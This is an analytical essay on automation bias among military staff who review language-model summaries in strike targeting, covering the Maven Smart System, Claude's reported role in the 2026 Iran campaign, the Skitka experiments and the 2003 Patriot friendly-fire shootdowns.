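# Automation bias when language models summarize intelligence for lethal decisions

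## How model-written summaries reach the people who approve strikes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants instead of looking for evidence oneself. Pilots, doctors and air defense crews have shown it. Since late 2024, it has also been a risk in the United States military, which has connected large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, to the systems its staff use to sift intelligence and plan attacks. An officer deciding whether to bomb a building may now read a paragraph that a model condensed from hundreds of pages, some in a language the officer does not know.

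Software of this sort is a decision-support system, which gathers, ranks or interprets information and formally leaves the decision to a person. Supporters think it can help staffs that have far more data than they can read. Others doubt that the person will really still be deciding. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes Nilza Amaral of the London research institute Chatham House, who fears that approval "could end up just being a mere formality". To judge that fear, one has to know who sees what text, and when.

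### One target, step by step

In an invented case, analysts suspect that a walled compound near a port holds anti-ship missiles. The compound passes through roughly eight steps between the first photograph and the last, though armed forces divide the work differently and the steps overlap.

The first step is collection. In the sequence that Shashank Joshi of The Economist describes in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), a commander asks for options and an intelligence directorate goes to work on satellite images, intercepted signals and other material. Each original intercept, image, interview or document is a source report, and there are too many to read. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a commercial satellite company executive's estimate that one analyst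 would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. A language model can translate a week of intercepts about the compound and summarize them in a few lines, but whoever reads those lines is already one step removed from the evidence.

In the next stage, target development, analysts work out what the compound is for, who uses it and exactly where it is, and they enter the result in a database that may hold thousands of possible targets. They also keep "no strike" lists of places such as schools. This stage produces a target nomination, an unapproved proposal to attack a person or object. Language models can be used most at this stage, to draft the description, pull up related reports and sort the candidates. According to Klare, commanders using the American system can generate target lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic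 importance.

A reviewer, meaning anyone who must check a nomination before it goes to the commander, then validates that it is accurate and current. Much of the American data comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency. When it is old, officers are supposed to refresh it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but in the opening days of a war they sometimes do not, The New York Times (2026) reported. Part of validation, called "target vetting", tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It is optional under current US doctrine, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. A model could help with validation by comparing the nomination with newer source reports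 and flagging contradictions. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, has reportedly expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since a strike on a school in Minab, Iran (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026). If one model drafts the nomination and a similar one checks it, both may miss the same errors.

For the collateral damage estimate, a specialist called a weaponeer matches available munitions to the compound, and staff estimate how many civilians the blast would probably kill or injure and which neighboring buildings it would damage. They work from maps, images and weapons data. Most of this is calculation and needs no language model, but the estimate also depends on written reports. A sentence in the file saying that the house next door is empty can completely change the result.

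A lawyer then advises the commander on the legal consequences of various strikes, working largely from a file that others have put together. A model can draft or shorten that file. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the American system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

The approving commander, the officer with authority to order the attack, usually has the least time to consider any one target and sees the shortest document about it. That document states what the target is, why it matters, which weapon would be used, how many civilians are at risk, and what the lawyer thinks. A language model may have processed any of this information two or three steps earlier.

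Between approval and the strike, planners add the compound to the war plan and operations staff write the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives 72 hours as the standard lead time for planning a day's sorties and argues that AI could shorten it a great deal. That would make air power more responsive, but it would also remove hours in which somebody might have noticed a mistake.

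In the last step, assessment, analysts study images of the damage and judge whether to strike again. Klare writes that the American system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, so a summary of one attack can become part of the evidence for the next.

### The Maven Smart System

The system is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage that nobody had time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

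Users see a map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites, and the number has risen since. In one program, a user can click on a detected object, compare the aircraft or units that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to do this by moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimated that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. The time saved is a strong argument for the software, provided staff spend it on analysis and not on more targets.

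Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A month later the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

The language models sit in a layer that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, which saw unpublished company documents, lists several tools built on it. Maven Threads lets users analyze documents they upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organization's own information, and Maven Logic lets people who can't program build functions on top of a model. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses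 of action. They can also take in thousands of detections from image-recognition software and look for patterns over time. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned features, set in an invented scenario, an analyst typed questions about the battlefield, received proposed courses of action and moved the plan forward from the same window.

Model-written text can also enter military paperwork without Maven. The Pentagon runs a separate chatbot service, GenAI.mil, for unclassified work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official with access to the service who described an order that subordinates run every product through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. The official was not talking about targeting, but staff who form such habits are likely to carry them into other work.

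### What Claude did in the Iran war, and what replaced it

Anthropic's Claude was the model inside Maven when the United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. Accounts conflict about what Claude did in Maven.

The Decoder's article on the target databases puts Claude's role most bluntly, saying it "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one". The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Olson (2026) in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, listed "target identification" among Central Command's uses of the model, along with intelligence assessments and simulated battles. Officials described a more modest role to The New York Times, which reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One's analysis gives the model a still smaller role. It describes Claude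 as an add-on to Maven, whose functions for fusing data and assessing damage are older than any large language model, and as a sophisticated interface that helps synchronize the other components.

The claim that Claude suggested 1,000 targets probably confuses targets suggested with targets struck, and Claude with Maven. The US military hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). As retold in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), the Washington Post story behind many later accounts opens with the same number of targets struck. According to The Decoder's earlier article, the Post reported that the system as a whole suggested "hundreds" of targets, with coordinates and priorities.

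So the strong claim looks wrong in its details, but even under the official description, the software has more influence than it first appears. If software directs an officer to a point of interest, and the officer looks there and writes a nomination, the software has shaped the target list and what the officer did not look at, without creating any targets itself.

Maven has since stopped using Claude, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", Vincent reported. He added that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than either. In early October the BBC reported that the whole department had stopped using Claude, a story carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja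 de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, named the replacements on television days later. They are models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models with openly available weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The people who build each application choose its model.

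The reviewer's job is harder because two summaries on the same screen may come from different models with different weaknesses, and experience with one is a poor guide to the other. The software is also still changing. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that relies on software agents, which are programs that carry out several steps by themselves.

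### Twenty people for the work of 2,000

In nearly every account of Maven, 20 people now do targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison comes from a 2024 analysis of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The corps first tested Maven in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps had built its targeting around the system.

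According to a passage quoted by CSIS, the corps showed "an ability to match the performance" of the 2003 cell for time-critical targets, a cell that many regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps used roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell. CSIS ties the result to the Scarlet Dragon exercise series in 2023 and 2024, whereas Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022. Either way, the corps was working in exercises, where scenarios are planned and a wrong target nomination kills nobody, while the 2003 cell was working in a war.

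The number also measures output per person. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence covers speed and staffing, not how often the smaller team was wrong. Some of the 1,980 people that team does without presumably spent their days copying coordinates from one terminal to another, and losing that work does no harm. But others might have recognized a building that the smaller team would not.

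Sankar gave a more extreme figure in the television interview. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can do it in four hours with AI. That is a little over 14 seconds per strike. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and he was describing planning, so the figure doesn't measure how long anyone spends checking a target. But finished plans could reach reviewers at that pace, and the reviewers read no faster than before.

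### Neither an autonomous weapon nor an image classifier

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite as examples the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems of the 1980s, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators turned on that mode. Maven is not an autonomous weapon. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets, and Sankar denies that AI is picking them.

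Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define military decision support by six functions, one of which is to automate the steps that carry out a decision, such as writing and sending the order to the unit that will fire. Software can therefore do most of the work before and after the decision. A human must still make the decision itself, but that rule does not determine how much the human knows when making it.

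Language models also differ from earlier software. Project Maven began with image classifiers, which draw a box around an object in a picture and label it. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as poor weather. Older software also includes scoring and recommendation systems such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which flag people and buildings as possible targets.

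When a classifier draws a box around an object in an image, the reviewer can look at the object, and a trained eye can often see that a supposed missile launcher is a water truck. A language model's summary replaces the source reports on the screen, so to check it the reviewer has to find them, open them and perhaps get someone to translate them again. This takes far more time and effort than checking a box. Errors in a summary are also harder to count. Engineers can test a classifier against pictures with known contents and arrive at a figure like 60 percent, but a summary can leave out the one report that mattered even if every sentence in it is correct.

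## What automation bias is, and how it differs from related errors

Suppose a reviewer reads a model's summary of the compound near the port and passes the nomination on, and the compound turns out to be a boatyard. The mistake alone doesn't show automation bias. The reviewer may have checked everything available, or may have been sure that the compound held missiles before seeing the summary. These failures have different remedies. Retraining reviewers, for example, won't prevent mistaken strikes caused by an outdated database.

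### The definition

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats the core of their definition, a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". Someone who shows automation bias uses the machine's output as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, instead of examining evidence that they could and should have examined.

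*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, gives a longer version of the definition that adds the two errors that result. A commission error is acting on wrong output from the machine. In the port case, a reviewer would commit this error by approving because the summary described the trucks at the gate as missile carriers when the photograph shows water tankers. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not mention it. The summary might leave out an intercept in which a caretaker complains that two families have moved into the east wing, so the reviewer never learns of them.

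Omission errors are probably the worse problem with summaries, because a reviewer has nothing to check when the summary leaves out a report. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground without the crew stepping in.

### The 1999 experiment

People also miss things when no machine is involved, so a list of accidents can't show that automation caused them. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the design and figures.

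Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Over the eight flights, a hundred events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a waypoint, required a button press. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. The experimenters told them that the aid was not completely reliable and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the hundred events and a wrong instruction for another six.

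On the six events without a prompt, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. When the aid gave six wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the instruments that contradicted the aid were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none. There is no control group for the wrong instructions, because students without the aid did not receive any.

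Over all hundred events, students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, so a commander who cared only about the total would keep the aid. Students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. The abstract of the published article emphasizes that students without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true only for those 12 events.

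The students underestimated the aid but still relied on it when they shouldn't have. On average they thought it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

Officers approving strikes are in a very different position from undergraduates pressing buttons for course credit, and they have better reasons to be careful. But the students could check the aid with almost no time or effort, by glancing at another part of the screen. A reviewer working from a summary can need hours to check it against the evidence.

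Skitka then asked whether people fail to look at the other evidence or look at it and discount it. In three further studies, participants read about an airplane, a car and a nuclear plant in which a computer and a gauge disagreed. This time both sources were equally prominent, and participants knew how reliable each one was. The bias disappeared, and people mostly followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people with automated aids stop searching too early but do not discount other evidence they have seen. If so, a summary that takes the source reports off the screen removes the condition under which people judged well.

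That account is probably incomplete. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes experiments in which people opened information that proved the software wrong and still made the error, an effect called looking but not seeing. This counts as automation bias only if people without the software's advice would have noticed the contradiction, because that would mean the advice caused the error.

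### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley proposed broader terms that the field still uses. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and automation bias is one form of it. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, usually because of false alarms. Designers often set an alarm without considering how rare its target is. If one building in 1,000 holds weapons and a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it produces about ten false alarms for every real find, and analysts learn to ignore it.

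Automation abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how people will then perform. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already described the result in industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Suppose a headquarters cuts its reviewers from 100 to five because the new software is fast, and the five no longer open the source reports. An investigator who looks only at the reviewers will find misuse and miss the earlier abuse that explains it.

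### Errors that look the same from outside

Complacency is the error most closely related to automation bias. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, it occurs when someone monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and performance suffers. The typical case is a control-room operator who stops looking at the dials, whereas automation bias mostly concerns what people do with a recommendation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that explained both by how people divide limited attention. The two overlap so much that an omission error can count as either. Complacency is easier to detect early, though, because a supervisor can count how often reviewers open source reports and doesn't have to wait for a nomination to turn out wrong.

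Anchoring is the pull of whatever figure or description a person meets first, from a machine or anywhere else. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If an analyst thinks 20 people live in a building, the software suggests 4, and the analyst settles on 12, then w is 0.5, because the analyst has moved halfway toward the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumor cells in images first alone and later with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answers nearly as much as the experts' own first estimates did. The researchers counted automation bias only when wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, and it occurred at a rate of about 7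 percent.

Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway toward independent, well-intentioned advice is generally rational, so a weight of 0.5 is not a fault in itself. Both of their measures also require a judgment that the person formed before seeing the advice. A reviewer who first hears of the compound from the summary has no such judgment, so an investigator can't tell afterwards how much the summary influenced the reviewer.

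Confirmation bias starts with the person's own belief. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who overweight evidence for the diagnosis they already presume and ignore evidence against it. An analyst who was already sure that the compound stores missiles, and skims the summary for sentences that agree, would have done the same with a colleague's memo. Language models may combine confirmation bias with automation bias. If the analyst asks a model for evidence of the missiles, the reply may lean toward that hypothesis, and the analyst may then mistake it for independent support.

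Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's output although it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues point out that someone with strong automation bias can't be averse to the same system, but someone without the bias isn't necessarily averse and may just be using the system well. Their example of aversion is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. But if crew members misread their displays because they expected an attack, the error was confirmation bias, and trusting Aegis more might not have prevented it.

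It can still be reasonable to trust a system that is usually accurate. Lee and See separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. People short of time may rely on a system they don't much trust, and the students' low estimates of the aid are consistent with this. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Nobody can do that every time without knowing the answer in advance, so a fairer standard is whether the amount of checking suits the system's record and the consequences of a mistake. Lee and See add that trust should be specific to each function. A reviewer may have good reason to trust a system's coordinates but none to trust its translation of dialect slang.

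A reviewer may also rely on software because they were ordered to. Kahn and colleagues, citing the legal scholars Dorsey and Bo, treat over-reliance as human error unless operating procedures instruct people to follow recommendations without critical thought. Bainbridge called an operator in that position a "transducer", a part that converts one signal into another, and said the computer could just as well use a more reliable one. Responsibility for this reliance lies mainly with whoever wrote the rule, and it should stop soon after the rule changes, whereas automation bias may well persist.

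### Hard cases

Suppose instead that a reviewer does check the nomination for the port compound. The reviewer finds an entry for a naval missile store in the target database, compares the coordinates, studies the photograph on file and approves. But the entry is eight years old, and the navy has since sold the site. On these facts, the error is not automation bias, because the reviewer looked for evidence and was misled by an outdated record. A course on the dangers of trusting machines would not have prevented it.

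The verdict could change with the details. If the entry showed its date and the procedure called for fresh imagery, the reviewer stopped checking too early. Even then, the reviewer misplaced trust in a record that people had compiled, and could have done the same with a card index. But if software drew the nomination from that same database entry, the match between them was not an independent check. A reviewer who knew this and was still reassured by the match relied too much on the machine. If the reviewer couldn't have known, this was not overreliance, and the people to question are those who designed a display that hid where the information came from.

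A luckier reviewer approves 200 nominations in an afternoon without opening a single source report, and all 200 are right. A definition that counts only errors would find nothing here. But if automation bias means relying on output more than its accuracy warrants, the stakes matter as well. Roughly, a check is worth making when

e × r × L > c

where e is the chance that the nomination is wrong, r is the chance that a check would reveal this, L is the loss from a wrong approval and c is the verification cost. For a spelling checker, L is tiny and hardly anyone should bother. For a strike that could kill a family, L is so large that a chance of one in 1,000 justifies a good deal of work. This reviewer was biased and got away with it. The calculation can come out the other way when a missile battery is about to fire, because every minute of checking then puts other people at risk, and c is large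 too.

The last case concerns a commander who approves a doubtful strike for fear of what will happen otherwise. In Skitka's nuclear scenario, participants had to decide whether to shut down a reactor when only one of two sources reported a problem. They leaned toward the source that called for action, and much more so when doing nothing risked releasing radiation, regardless of how reliable that source was. A commander with the same inclination would have followed a lieutenant who urged the strike just as readily as software. Researchers can distinguish this error from automation bias by giving other people the same advice from a human, as Kahn and colleagues did in their experiment with West Point cadets. The two are hard to separate in the field because software that nominates targets always recommends action, so both push toward approval.

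### A thousand nominations

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 target nominations, of which 5 percent are wrong. They reject 30 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. These rates are invented for illustration.

Of the 50 wrong nominations, reviewers reject 15 and approve 35. Of the 950 right ones, they reject 95 and approve 855. So 35 of the 890 approved nominations, or 3.9 percent, are wrong. Without review, 5 percent would have been wrong. The reviewers therefore improve matters somewhat, but they also block 95 sound nominations. They may look worse to a commander than they are, because only 15 of their 110 rejections caught a mistake. A commander who notices this may well tell them to reject fewer nominations.

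If f is the share of right nominations that reviewers reject, and e and r keep their meanings from the formula above, the share of approvals that are wrong is

e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The table changes one rate at a time.

| Change | Wrong nominations approved | Right nominations lost | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (e = 5%, r = 30%, f = 10%) | 35 | 95 | 3.9% |
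| 1% of nominations are wrong | 7 | 99 | 0.8% |
| 20% of nominations are wrong | 140 | 80 | 16.3% |
| Reviewers reject 60% of the wrong ones | 20 | 95 | 2.3% |
| Reviewers reject 10% of the wrong ones | 45 | 95 | 5.0% |
| Reviewers reject 2% of the right ones | 35 | 19 | 3.6% |
| Reviewers reject 30% of the right ones | 35 | 285 | 5.0% |

In both rows that end at 5.0 percent, reviewers reject right and wrong nominations at the same rate. This shortens the list of approved targets but leaves the proportion of mistakes in it unchanged, so a high number of rejections doesn't show that a review works. Rejecting fewer of the right nominations keeps many more of them on the list and doesn't change the number of wrong strikes.

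Percentages also don't show volume. If faster software delivers 3,000 nominations at the original rates, 3.9 percent of approvals are still wrong, but the number of wrong approvals rises from 35 to 105.

The table can't show how many of the 35 wrong approvals come from automation bias. To work that out, we would need to know what the same reviewers would have decided without the machine's text. Skitka and her colleagues got this kind of baseline from students who worked unaided. If the reviewers would have rejected 60 percent of the wrong nominations when working directly from source reports, they would still have approved 20, and reliance on the machine accounts for the other 15.

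### Why a more accurate machine can get less checking

Each row of the table changes one rate and holds the others fixed, but reviewers would probably work differently if the software improved. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that more accurate decision support tends to increase automation bias, leaving clinicians less able to notice when the software fails. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* likewise links complacency to highly reliable systems and cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than people working by hand. Part of the effect may come from consistent accuracy. In the review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues quote, people made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

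One reason is that checking finds an error less often. At the rates in the example, reviewers catch one wrong nomination for every 67 they check. If only 1 percent are wrong, they catch one for every 333. At five minutes per nomination, the time between catches rises from five and a half hours to 28 hours, or about three and a half working days. People who go that long without finding an error tend to check less carefully, especially when checking is laborious. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on a labeling task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

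Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She saw a deeper problem in installing a machine because it decides better than the operator, and then asking the operator to make sure it decides well. She called this "an impossible task", because if the machine weighs more factors than a person can follow, the person can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable.

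Language models may cause the same relaxation without being more accurate. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that the models' advice comes with fluent explanations, which make it more credible to the reader.

A more accurate machine can lead to more wrong approvals if reviewers relax, but only if its error rate stays above a certain level. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers reject 30 percent of the wrong ones, so they approve 35. If an upgrade lowers the error rate to 4 percent but reviewers then reject only 10 percent of the wrong nominations, they approve 36. If the upgrade lowers the error rate to 2 percent, they approve at most 20, even if they catch none. The break-even error rate is e(1 − r), where e is the original error rate and r is the share of wrong nominations that reviewers originally rejected. In this example it is 3.5 percent. Below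 that rate, the same number of nominations can't produce more wrong approvals than before, however few errors the reviewers catch.

This reassurance depends on the error rate staying where it was when it was measured. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system can meet a case unlike its training data and confidently give a wrong answer, which a busy clinician doesn't question. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites findings that automation bias is particularly strong in ambiguous or rare cases and under time pressure. All of these conditions are present in the first week of a war, along with databases that nobody has had time to update. If 20 percent of nominations are wrong that week, reviewers who still reject 30 percent of the wrong ones approve 140 wrong nominations per 1,000. If a year of excellent software has made reviewers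 less vigilant, so that they reject only 10 percent of the wrong ones, they approve 180.

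## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and trust taught by training

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, gave its crews good reason to trust it during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense. But US crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Those shootdowns made up 18 percent of the US crews' 11 engagements, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

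Counting by flights gives a very different but equally correct figure. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. There were more than 4,500 friendly sorties for each Iraqi missile, so software that mistook one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would have produced as many false missiles as real ones. Patriot's success in hitting missiles therefore gave its crews little evidence about whether the next track labeled a missile was one.

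John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorizes it, but fires in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles, and the Army's first guidance was not to use automatic mode. That guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to work through an engagement by hand.

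### The Tornado

On the night of March 22, 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF board of inquiry's findings on what happened next.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Patriot's software sorts tracks by flight profile and other characteristics, and the Tornado's descent met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile heading straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no answer. The crew fired, as their rules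 for self-defense allowed, and their missile killed both airmen instantly.

The crew did check, but the check failed because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used, although a transponder without power wouldn't have answered that one either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained, that their battery had hit a real ballistic missile the day before, and that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

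The British board thought the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may start from different moments. With a minute, the crew might have asked the neighboring battery what it could see, but ten seconds would have left them time to do little more than accept or reject the label.

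### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. As they passed near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the battalion's command center designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was the same target. These reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to a US Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

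There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If that happened here, the agreement between the batteries was very weak evidence of a missile, because their radars had created the track together.

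In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the command center then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew toward a missile that did not exist, activated its seeker and homed in on White's aircraft.

In the Post's account, however, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. A deliberate launch would mean that the director believed a false track. If Hawley is right, the director also misunderstood the state of the weapon and thought he still had a decision to make. That would be a mistake about what the machine would do next rather than automation bias, since he wasn't following a recommendation to fire. The new safeguard, standby, made this mistake possible because it gave people a second look only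 if whoever ended it knew that ending it was the decision to fire.

### What the inquiries blamed

Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense". They blamed the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Caplin (2004), then a junior defense minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

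Several of the other factors were American. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because its programmers had based them on the many types in use around the world. The board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The crew's training had also covered generic threats and not how to recognize a false alarm. The board also criticized the rules of engagement, and the planning that sent returning aircraft through the area without regard to where the Patriot batteries were. By the board's findings, though, a reply from the Tornado's encrypted transponder would have prevented the shootdown however much the crew trusted their screen, so their trust was at most one of several necessary causes.

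The Defense Science Board reviewed the whole campaign and found three shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had won support for fixing it. Air defense systems did not share what they detected, which left a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operation was largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control.

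The Army's own board of inquiry criticized the training most harshly. In its classified report, which Hawley quotes, the board called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard" and faulted an emphasis on "rote drills" at the expense of judgment.

Hawley's project began in 2004 with an email from Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, where the Army trained its air defenders. Vane asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted an explanation of how his branch had reached a point where the two incidents were almost inevitable, not another analysis of the incidents themselves. To find out, Hawley's team read the boards' reports, interviewed people and watched crews train.

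### How the Army taught trust

Hawley's explanation starts years before the war, with what Parasuraman and Riley called automation abuse. Patriot's designers paid little attention to which tasks they were leaving to the operators, or to whether people could do them. A series of operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the test findings did not reach the crews' training courses or procedures.

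The 1991 war made the problem worse because Patriot seemed to have done well against Iraqi Scud missiles, although critics have disputed its record ever since. Hawley quotes what the branch came to emphasize: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Users still believed that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. Meanwhile, the Army cut training and crew experience.

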